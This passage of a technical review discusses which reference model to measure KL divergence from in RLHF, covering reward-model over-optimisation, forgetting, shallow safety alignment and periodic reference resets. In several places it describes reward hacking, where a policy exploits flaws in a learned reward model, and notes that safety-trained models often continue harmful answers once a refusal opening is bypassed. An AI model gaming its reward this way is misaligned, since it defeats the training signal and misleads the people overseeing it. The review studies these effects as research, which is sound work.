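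Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a bound that weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. The gold reward lost by optimising a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's average error on the reference's responses, scaled by the spread of the gold reward on those responses. With rewards between −1 and 1, the constant can be as large as 7.4 when the KL penalty's weight β is 1, and about 12,000 when β is 0.25. These are worst cases, and real losses may be far smaller. But when the penalty is weak, a reward model's accuracy on the starting model's responses guarantees almost nothing.

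Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested a learned preference model on pairs of responses that the policy wrote at successive points in training. Its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result. Its error bound includes a term for the mismatch between the preference data and the trained policy, which can shrink if the data come from a policy closer to the trained one.

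All this supports the starting checkpoint only if that checkpoint produced the preference data, and often it didn't. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing, using pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, and then used the judges to train other models. KL from the starting policy therefore had no direct connection to the text the judges were trained on.

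On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating. When judge and policy both had four billion parameters, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961 on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, and the final ratings come from another model. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed collection of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses a policy writes as it changes.

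How the response pairs are chosen can matter too. Gölz and colleagues prove that when users disagree and the two responses in each pair are drawn in a correlated way, standard RLHF can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy within the KL cap, even with unlimited comparisons.

If the preference data came from some other model, the trust argument is a reason to measure KL from that model. If the data came from several models, the natural baseline is a mixture of them, and if people wrote the responses, there is no model to measure from. KL from the shared starting checkpoint is still useful for comparing methods, but it no longer indicates where the reward model will fail. Tang and colleagues brought the starting policy closer to the data by running SFT on all the responses in their preference datasets.

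Retraining the reward model midway creates a similar split. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies if developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model in each of k rounds, with each round covering a distance of d/k. The final gold reward is then

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

At the same total distance from the start, k rounds therefore yield b·d·log k more gold reward than one. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds become very short. If it is even roughly right, two runs at 25 nats from the same SFT model aren't equally over-optimised when one was trained against four reward models in turn and the other against only one.

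Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model as the annotator. Over four rounds the reward models became harder to exploit, especially when each new one was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Most methods gained little after the third round. Restarting every round from the SFT model was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting also helps with reporting, because the KL in every round is measured from the same starting model.

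*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* moves its training reference without restarting, and each time it also refits the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's. The paper's rationale is that the penalty should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and that this region has moved. In one summarisation experiment, plain PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries. Moving the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and doing both once gave 68.6%.

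Most of the improvement thus came from moving the reference, which weakens the penalty and lets the policy go further from the SFT model. Lowering β in PPO also weakens the penalty. Tuning β did improve PPO, but it still reached less gold reward for its KL than the full method. This comparison was possible because KL was reported from the SFT model for both methods. If each stage had been measured from its own reference, the two methods' KL values would not have been comparable.

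### Online and offline training at the same KL

Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training best illustrates what a shared starting checkpoint makes possible. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of labelled responses. Online methods keep sampling new responses from the current policy and have a learned preference model label them. Online training takes more compute, so it matters whether it gives better results.

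Tang and colleagues trained their online and offline runs with the same loss, IPO, and started them from the same SFT model. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled four public datasets. The offline runs trained directly on these labels. The online runs used a preference model trained on the same labels, so neither set of runs had better information about the golden model's preferences. This preference model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues then used the golden model to measure how often each policy beat a fixed, strong opponent, and plotted that win rate against KL from the SFT model.

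On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL, and a higher peak, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the offline curve pooled runs with several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed configuration.

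With the starting checkpoint and the loss held constant, Tang and colleagues could test explanations for online training's advantage one at a time. To test whether online training benefits from seeing more varied responses, they saved everything the online runs had generated, shuffled it, and gave it to the offline method. This helped little, except on the dataset of chatbot comparisons. To test whether the offline data were of low quality, they trained offline on the much better responses of the finished online policies, but the resulting policies barely improved on the SFT model. Data that resembled the SFT model's own output did help.

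If the online runs had started from a later checkpoint, none of these tests would have been conclusive, because any difference in the curves could have come from the extra training. The experiments used models that were not state of the art even in 2024, and don't show how the results would change with a better or worse SFT model.

### What the starting checkpoint leaves out

One objection is that KL from this baseline doesn't measure changes developers made before the starting checkpoint. A policy 5 nats from its SFT model could be 20 or 200 nats from the pretrained model, and the plot would look the same.

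A comparison of methods can reasonably leave out the change made by SFT, because every run inherits the same SFT stage. Measuring from the pretrained model would also add a term that can differ between runs, because it depends on the final policy's responses.

Suppose one method raises the probability of the careful summary from 0.20 to 0.50, while a broken one lowers it to zero. Both resulting policies are 0.223 nats from the SFT model. From the pretrained model, the first is 0.830 nats away and the broken one only 0.051. This is because the SFT stage had already moved the model towards careful summaries, and the first method moves it further in that direction while the broken one reverses the shift. Both sets of figures are correct, but only KL from the SFT model isolates what each method did.

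The objection does hold when the baseline comes after the point where the runs diverged. If one pipeline runs SFT, DPO and RL, and another runs SFT and RL, the DPO stage is part of what is being compared. Measuring the first pipeline's KL from its DPO model leaves out the change DPO made. The right baseline is the SFT model, provided both pipelines used the same one.

A ranking of methods from one starting checkpoint may not hold from another. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO beat DPO on summarisation with the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with win rates of 62.9% and 43.7%. These were averages over three repetitions, each with its own SFT model and reward data. The order reversed with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, where DPO won 64.8% of comparisons and PPO won 47.3%. The second result comes from a single run, and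 neither experiment compared the methods at the same KL. Even so, the reversal is reason enough to repeat a comparison from several starting checkpoints before calling one method better in general.

Finished models from different developers often have no checkpoint in common at all. For them, this baseline doesn't exist.

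## The case for the pretrained model

Models that share no SFT checkpoint may still share a pretrained one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The three Think models, which reason at length before answering, come from successive SFT, DPO and RL stages. The three Instruct models start from the Think SFT checkpoint and go through the same stages with different data. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the pretrained model to RL. The pretrained model is the only checkpoint in the set from which all twelve others descend, so putting them on one chart requires measuring KL from it.

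KL from the pretrained model also reflects the changes from every post-training stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the post-training recipe of OLMo 2, an earlier model in that family, which ends with two RL stages. Each stage's penalty measures KL from a frozen copy of the model that stage started with. The second stage's KL therefore leaves out the change made by the first, and both leave out the changes made by SFT and DPO.

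Third, developers limit KL to protect a model's abilities. A language model acquires much of its knowledge in pretraining, so on this view the pretrained model is the natural baseline.

### What a KL from the SFT model would miss

SFT can change a model more than RL does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the next-token probabilities of RL-trained models with those of the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B at each position in the RL models' responses to competition mathematics problems. After training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions. After SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, it was near zero at more than 98%. SFT on the same pretrained model changed the probabilities at many more positions, throughout the response.

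The few positions that RL changed mattered for accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the RL model's token choices into the pretrained model's text raised accuracy towards the RL model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the pretrained model's choices into the RL model's text erased the gain. No SFT stage preceded these RL runs. But if the same pattern holds when RL follows SFT, KL from the SFT model includes the sparse change made by RL and omits the dense change made by SFT.

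Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known measurement of KL from a pretrained model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and computed the KL between the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of the answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The chat models had learned to open with a refusal, but once a harmful answer had begun, they predicted its continuation much as the pretrained models did. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

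"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also shows why training might change only the opening words of an answer. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has learned only the right opening words already looks safe on ordinary tests, so training gets little signal to change the words that follow.

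A KL from the SFT model could have missed this pattern if SFT had already taught the refusals. Suppose the pretrained model opens with a refusal 5% of the time, the SFT model 95% and the final model 97%. For that opening choice, the final model's KL is 2.77 nats from the pretrained model but only 0.005 nats from the SFT model, so with the SFT baseline, safety training would seem to have done almost nothing. A single total for the whole response would also have hidden the pattern with either baseline.

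Researchers still use this measurement. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a safety-training method for reasoning models, averages the KL between the aligned model and its "base" at each token position, on safety prompts and on general prompts. The KL stays high throughout the response on the safety prompts and very low on the general ones. The general prompts serve as a control, because a change in style or format that affected every response would raise the KL there too.

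### How well KL predicts forgetting

The claim that KL tracks lost abilities rests on studies of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks while it learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use). Some versions used SFT and others used GRPO without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT versions had forgotten much more, as measured by six unrelated benchmarks.

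To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They pretrained it to classify images of digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right parity as an answer. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at classifying clothing. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

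These results use KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original model. Alignment results usually report the opposite direction, which did nearly as well in the small network, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the KL on prompts from the new task. This makes the measure practical, because whoever trains a large model has those prompts but can't list everything the model might forget.

The paper also tested whether KL explains the difference in forgetting. For the small network, the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least possible KL from the original model can be calculated, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches, which tends to be close to the original model because RL reweights responses the model already gives.

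This is good evidence for measuring KL from an original model, but weaker evidence for measuring it from the pretrained one. The "base" in the language-model experiments is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The original model was purely pretrained only in the small network. One could extend the result to argue that forgetting over a whole pipeline should follow KL from the pretrained model, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test that.

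*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) later found a looser link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52. It also started from instruction-tuned models and found that RL forgets less than SFT. One Qwen model, after SFT on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. A Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing. Even if KL ranks runs on one task fairly well, the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

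Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where the ranking fails within one task. Their RL model had a larger KL from the original model than their SFT model did, but it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept more of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task. They studied only one model, again Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they call the "pretrained base model".

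Penalising KL has mixed results too. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports virtually no forgetting when a small KL penalty is combined with replay, which mixes text resembling earlier training data into the new data. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and saw no more forgetting in most settings. They attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current responses. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that in robot-control models, such training also needs a large pretrained model and a method that updates few parameters to avoid forgetting.

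The form of the penalty may explain some of the disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that reasoning models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Models kept more of this ability when the penalty measured KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues did, on problems the initial model already solved reliably.

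There is also a reason why KL can't be a clean measure of loss. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect. Let Z be the probability of a correct response, and let π⁺ and π⁻ be the policy restricted to correct and to incorrect responses. Then

KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(Z_ref‖Z) + Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻)

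The first term compares only the two models' chances of being correct. The second covers changes among correct responses, such as the loss of a valid way to solve a problem, and the third covers changes among mistakes. If training raises the chance of a correct response from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the KL is 0.83 nats, and all of it comes from improvement. A reference that is less able at a task leaves more room for this kind of KL, and the pretrained model is often the least able checkpoint in the pipeline.

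### Abilities the pretrained model never had

Some of the abilities worth protecting come from post-training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned four finished models on news-style passages or biomedical documents and measured which skills declined. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the news passages, shows the pattern:

| Benchmark | Pretrained | After post-training | After fine-tuning on news |
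|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Fine-tuning mostly removed what post-training had added. Across benchmarks, how much a model gained in post-training correlated with how much it later lost in fine-tuning, at 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one set of reasoning problems from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on unrelated news raised it to 53.9. The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model's behaviour back towards that of its pretrained checkpoint.

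The most serious objection to the pretrained baseline is that KL from the pretrained model might fall while the model loses abilities. If further training completely undoes the SFT stage in the two-response example, KL from the pretrained model drops from 0.140 nats to zero, while KL from the SFT model rises from zero to 0.094 nats.

The same paper also correlated KL from the finished model with forgetting. Across two models and two sets of documents, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation uses only six training runs, so they show little more than that the link is not reliably strong.

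*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a clearer result for abilities that alignment itself adds. In its experiments, aligned models were fine-tuned on other tasks, and their safety and helpfulness rewards fell as KL grew from the "base", which here means the aligned model just before fine-tuning. A developer who wants to know whether a customer's fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety should therefore measure from the aligned model. The pretrained model suits questions about how the whole pipeline has affected abilities learned in pretraining.

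### Distance that is only format

Chat models receive prompts inside a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A pretrained model may never have seen these markers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which measures the diversity of responses at four stages of OLMo 2, gives the pretrained model plain prompts and each later model its own template. That is reasonable for sampling, but a KL computed this way compares two models that received different inputs. If the pretrained model is given the template instead, it has to continue text that may be unlike anything in its training.

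Format can account for much of the KL from the pretrained model. Suppose a chat model always ends its responses with an end-of-turn marker that the pretrained model gives a probability of one in a million. That single token adds 13.8 nats, more than the whole range of KL measured against SFT models in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' plots.

Changes in style also add to the KL from the pretrained model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared pretrained and aligned models token by token and found that they agreed on the top-ranked token at most positions. They differed mainly in stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and differed more early in the response. *Sparse but Critical* also found the largest average changes at the start of responses, after training on mathematics. These findings complicate Qi and colleagues' result, because they show that a high KL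 in the first few tokens is common after post-training and isn't in itself a sign of shallow safety training. The experiment with refusal openings is better evidence that safety training is shallow.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates format from safety. It trains models to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer, and compares an aligned model, an unaligned one and the "base". Both trained models differ sharply from the base at the first token because they begin with an assessment, while the base starts answering at once. This difference is unrelated to which trained model is safe. The KL between the aligned and unaligned models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Only this comparison shows where safety training has an effect, because the two models share a format.

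Prompting the pretrained model might remove part of the problem. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that pretrained models behave very much like aligned ones after a suitable opening context, so a researcher could use the pretrained model with a fixed prompt of example dialogues as the baseline. Bai and colleagues' context-distilled baseline was close to this. A report would then have to include the prompt, because it is part of the baseline.

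### A few responses can dominate the total

KL has no upper limit. If one response in a hundred is so unlike pretraining text that its log-ratio is 500, it adds 5 nats to the average. Most samples of 50 responses will contain no such response, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one happens to be drawn. The same can happen with an SFT baseline, but extreme ratios should be rarer because the SFT model has learned the format and style of the responses.

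For this reason *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any token, even where one model gives a token zero probability. The cap prevents extreme tokens from dominating the average over tokens. But the formulas for the reward–KL frontier use KL, so Jensen–Shannon values can't be plotted on the same axis.

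### Pretrained models that are missing or not shared

The pretrained model is a shared baseline only within a model family. Llama and Qwen models start from different pretrained models, so 5 nats from one is not comparable with 5 nats from the other. Their tokenizers also differ, so KL per token has a different unit in each family. *I've Seen How This Goes* avoids a similar problem in its own measure by counting bytes instead of tokens. Measuring KL per byte would give both families the same unit, but their baselines would still differ.

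Even within a model family, "pretrained" can be ambiguous. The Olmo 3 pretrained model was trained on 6 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens from a separate mix (midtraining), and was then extended to handle longer inputs. If a developer includes questions and answers in the midtraining data, the resulting model is already closer to a chat model, so every later KL measured from it is smaller than it would be from the checkpoint before midtraining.

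Outsiders often have no pretrained checkpoint to measure from. Developers of proprietary models generally keep their weights private, and some open releases contain only the finished model. The developer can still publish a KL from the pretrained model, but nobody else can check it or measure a rival method against the same baseline. The Olmo families are unusual in releasing the checkpoint from each stage of training.

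### When reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model

When there is no SFT stage, the two baselines are the same model, because RL starts from the pretrained model. This is the case in *DAPO*, the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Lambert shows the log of one such run, which trained OLMo 2 with GRPO and no KL penalty for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while KL from the pretrained model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape.

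Most of the format problem also disappears. The policy and the baseline start as the same model with the same prompt, so the KL is zero at the first step whatever template the developers use. Any format that appears later was learned through RL and belongs in the total KL.

Comparing an RL-Zero model with a Think model from Olmo 3 is harder. Their last common checkpoint is the pretrained model, so the argument for a shared starting point and the argument for the pretrained model both support using it as the baseline. But only the Think model's KL includes the response format learned in SFT. Part of the gap between their KL values may come from format, and a control set of ordinary prompts, like the one in *SAVeR$^2$*, would help show how much.

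## The case for a reference that moves during training

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero starts RL from a pretrained model, but that model is the KL reference for only the first 400 of 10,400 training steps. The developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and used a KL penalty weight of 0.001. By the end, the penalty measured distance from a model that had already been through 10,000 steps of RL. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same penalty weight and replacement interval.

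DeepSeek explains that a policy learning long chains of reasoning over thousands of training steps can move far from its first reference, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

### What a reset does

A reference reset copies the policy's current weights into the reference. This changes the KL penalty but not the policy, so the model answers every prompt as it did before.

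The two-response summariser shows why resetting the reference restarts learning. With β = 1 and the SFT model as reference, the optimal policy writes the careful summary with probability 0.40. Training shifts probability toward the response with the higher penalised reward, r − β · log(π/π_ref). At this optimum, the penalised reward is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 for the careful summary and 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 for the sloppy one, so learning stops. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes both log-ratios zero. The penalised rewards return to 1 and 0, and training again shifts probability toward the careful summary.

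Even with resets, a reference lasts much longer than a sampling snapshot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew a new batch of 8,192 responses every 16 steps, so each reference stayed in place for about 25 snapshots.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), a recipe for prolonged RL on reasoning tasks, resets the reference when the reward stops rising. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ProRL's developers reported that the KL penalty against a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates.

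*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes the practice in more detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because their starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. They thought the argument for dropping the penalty applied mostly to models that have had no SFT.

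The training consisted of eight runs. Towards the end of the first, validation scores became unstable, and continuing without a reset led to a sharp drop in performance on competitive programming problems. The team reset the reference and resumed with the same set-up, and the scores improved. They reset it again when scores fell or levelled off, sometimes after a sudden jump in KL from the current reference.

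The second run is the best evidence here that resets help, because the training set-up otherwise stayed the same. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, its running record of past gradients, and that alone might have stabilised training. Later runs also used new data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, more samples per prompt and a longer context window. The final model scored 14.7% higher than its starting point on mathematics and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles, but it is unclear how much of that came from the resets.

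### Why k rounds at β equal one round at β/k

Suppose training converges fully between resets and the reward stays the same. Call the first model π₀. The first round's optimal policy, π₁, is π₀ tilted by exp(r/β), and the second round tilts π₁ in the same way:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z₂(x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(2r(x,y)/β) / (Z₁(x) · Z₂(x))

The Z terms don't depend on the response, so they merge into a single constant. After k rounds

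π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x,y)/β) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(β/k))

This is the optimal policy for one round at weight β/k with π₀ as the reference. If the rounds use different weights, the reciprocals of the weights add, so one round at β = 1 followed by one at β = 0.5 gives the same policy as a single round at β = 1/3.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same algebra to avoid retraining. It starts with an SFT model and a policy aligned at weight β. To get the policy for weight β/λ, it divides the aligned policy's probabilities by the SFT model's, raises that ratio to the power λ, and multiplies the result by the SFT model's probabilities. Setting λ = k gives the policy after k rounds of resets.

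In the summarisation example, four rounds at β = 1 give:

| Round | Equivalent single weight | Probability of careful summary | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1.27 |

A paper that reported only "β = 1" would describe all four rows correctly, even though the policy in the last row is more than eleven times as far from the SFT model as the policy in the first. KL from the current reference ends lower than it began because there is less left to learn.

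DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps make 26 intervals of 400 steps between reference updates. If the policy had converged in each interval, the published KL weight of 0.001 would have been equivalent to a weight of about 0.00004 on KL measured from the pretrained model. The true equivalent weight is unknown, for two reasons. First, the policy probably didn't converge within 400 steps, and if it didn't, it moved less than this calculation implies. Second, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt.

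Even without resets, a weight this small only loosely limits how far the policy can move from the reference. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on reward minus penalty, so β times its KL can't exceed the reward it gained. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL can be at most 1/β, which is 1,000 nats at DeepSeek's weight and 10,000 at NVIDIA's.

The identity also shows the main danger of resets. As k grows, β/k approaches zero, so repeated resets eventually allow the collapse onto the highest-scoring response that the penalty is meant to prevent. That may be acceptable when a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model it risks over-optimisation. DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where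 the policy exploits flaws in the reward.

### How a fixed reference can stall training

Huang and colleagues find that a fixed reference can make training exponentially slower. Choosing a smaller β at the start may therefore not be a full substitute for resets, even though, by the identity, both lead to the same result if every round converges.

Their analysis depends on coverage, the average number of samples a model needs to produce one optimal response. They consider REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on. REINFORCE learns from the policy's own samples, so it has almost nothing to learn from if the policy almost never writes an optimal response.

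Training can make the best response less likely even as expected reward rises. Suppose a prompt has one best response with reward 1 and probability 10%, one good response with reward 0.9 and probability 60%, and thirty useless responses with reward 0 and probability 1% each. The expected reward is 0.64. The policy has a separate score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities. REINFORCE raises a response's score by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At a learning rate of 1, the best response's score rises by 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036, and the good one's by 0.60 × 0.26 = 0.156. The good response gains more because the policy samples it more often. After the step, expected reward rises to 0.67, but the best response's probability falls from 10% to 9.4%.

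A fully converged round at β = 1 would have raised the best response's probability to 13.3%, since multiplying by exp(r/β) always gives the highest-reward response the largest relative increase. The loss therefore comes from the path the gradient steps take.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which such losses compound. The starting model gives the optimal responses a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE first makes these responses exponentially rare in 1/√ε on its way to a policy within ε of the highest possible reward, even though expected reward keeps rising. The learning signal then nearly vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Best-of-n would need only a handful of samples from the starting model to find an optimal response.

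A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. Its weight can be at most on the order of ε, or the policy could never get close to the highest reward. But a penalty that weak pulls the policy back noticeably only after the optimal responses have become exponentially rare.

With resets, the penalty can be strong because each round needs only a small improvement near the current reference. Such improvements are easy to reach without losing coverage, and they accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its own optimal policy, the shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most β · log(2C)/T, where C is the starting model's coverage. For most prompts, every intermediate policy also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model.

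To meet the theorem's condition, each round must end very close to its optimal policy. For C = 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.05, the condition is 50 rounds, each ending within about 0.0000002 nats of its optimal policy. This is a sufficient condition, and real training may succeed with far less, but Huang and colleagues argue that developers should solve each round more thoroughly than the one to four gradient steps now common allow.

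The assumptions are restrictive. The collapse theorem assumes a single prompt, a separate adjustable score for every response, and exact gradients. These assumptions rule out noise and interference between prompts as causes, but the theorem proves only that collapse can happen. How often it happens in language models is an open question, though Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist. Their full guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, that the reward is linear in those features, and that each response is one indivisible unit. All the results also assume that the reward is the true objective, so they don't cover a policy that exploits a flawed reward model.

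The same theory covers the algorithms behind Kimi K1.5 and K2, which have no explicit KL term. They use least squares to fit the log-ratio between the new and previous policies to the reward. The previous policy acts as the reference, so the reference changes every round. A reader looking for a "reference model" could easily miss it.

### Testing resets against a smaller β

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests the identity most directly. The experimenters trained models with GRPO to summarise Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the preference data and judge the results. Runs with resets replaced the reference every 200 steps and used penalty weights from 0.2 to 0.4. Runs with a fixed reference used weights from 0.03 to 0.10, so the experimenters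 tuned each method separately.

They then repeated the comparison on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the annotator and judge. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses:

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
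| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets gave large gains for three of the four summarisation models but none for the strongest. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. On general instructions, the effect was close to zero for two models and negative for the third.

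Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm model, each time with a new SFT model and reward model. Resets did worse than the fixed reference twice (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and better once (42.4% against 38.5%). The averages are almost identical. Resets did better only with the most accurate reward model, which is unexpected if they mainly help against bad reward models. These runs were also short. At the usual interval, the 500 steps of the smallest and largest models would have allowed only two resets, so they may be a weak test.

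On summarisation, though, a weaker penalty clearly did not account for all of the gains. By the identity, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one round at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed weight they tried did as well as resetting at the same KL. They also kept the first reference and lowered the weight to β/2, β/3 and so on whenever a reset would have occurred, which gives each round the same optimal policy as resetting would. This improved on a constant weight but fell short of the resets.

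The proposed explanation is that reward hacking often means finding a narrow peak in the reward model's scores, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Within each round, the gradient shrank once the reward had levelled off, the policy settled into a flatter region, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next round started from that region, with a penalty for leaving it. Longer rounds generally worked better, which fits this account. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and text doesn't fit either assumption very well.

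This mechanism differs from the one in Huang and colleagues' theory, though both papers support the same practice. If a loss of coverage had held back the fixed-reference run, its proxy reward should have been lower too, and it wasn't. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that needs no reference. It penalises the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, and with the largest model it had a 59.2% win rate on AlpacaFarm, higher than both methods in the table.

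### Moving references in DPO and weight averaging

DPO has no separate penalty, but its loss contains a reference model, and that model can move as well. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two ways of moving it and called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". A hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. A soft update blends them after every step:

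new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights

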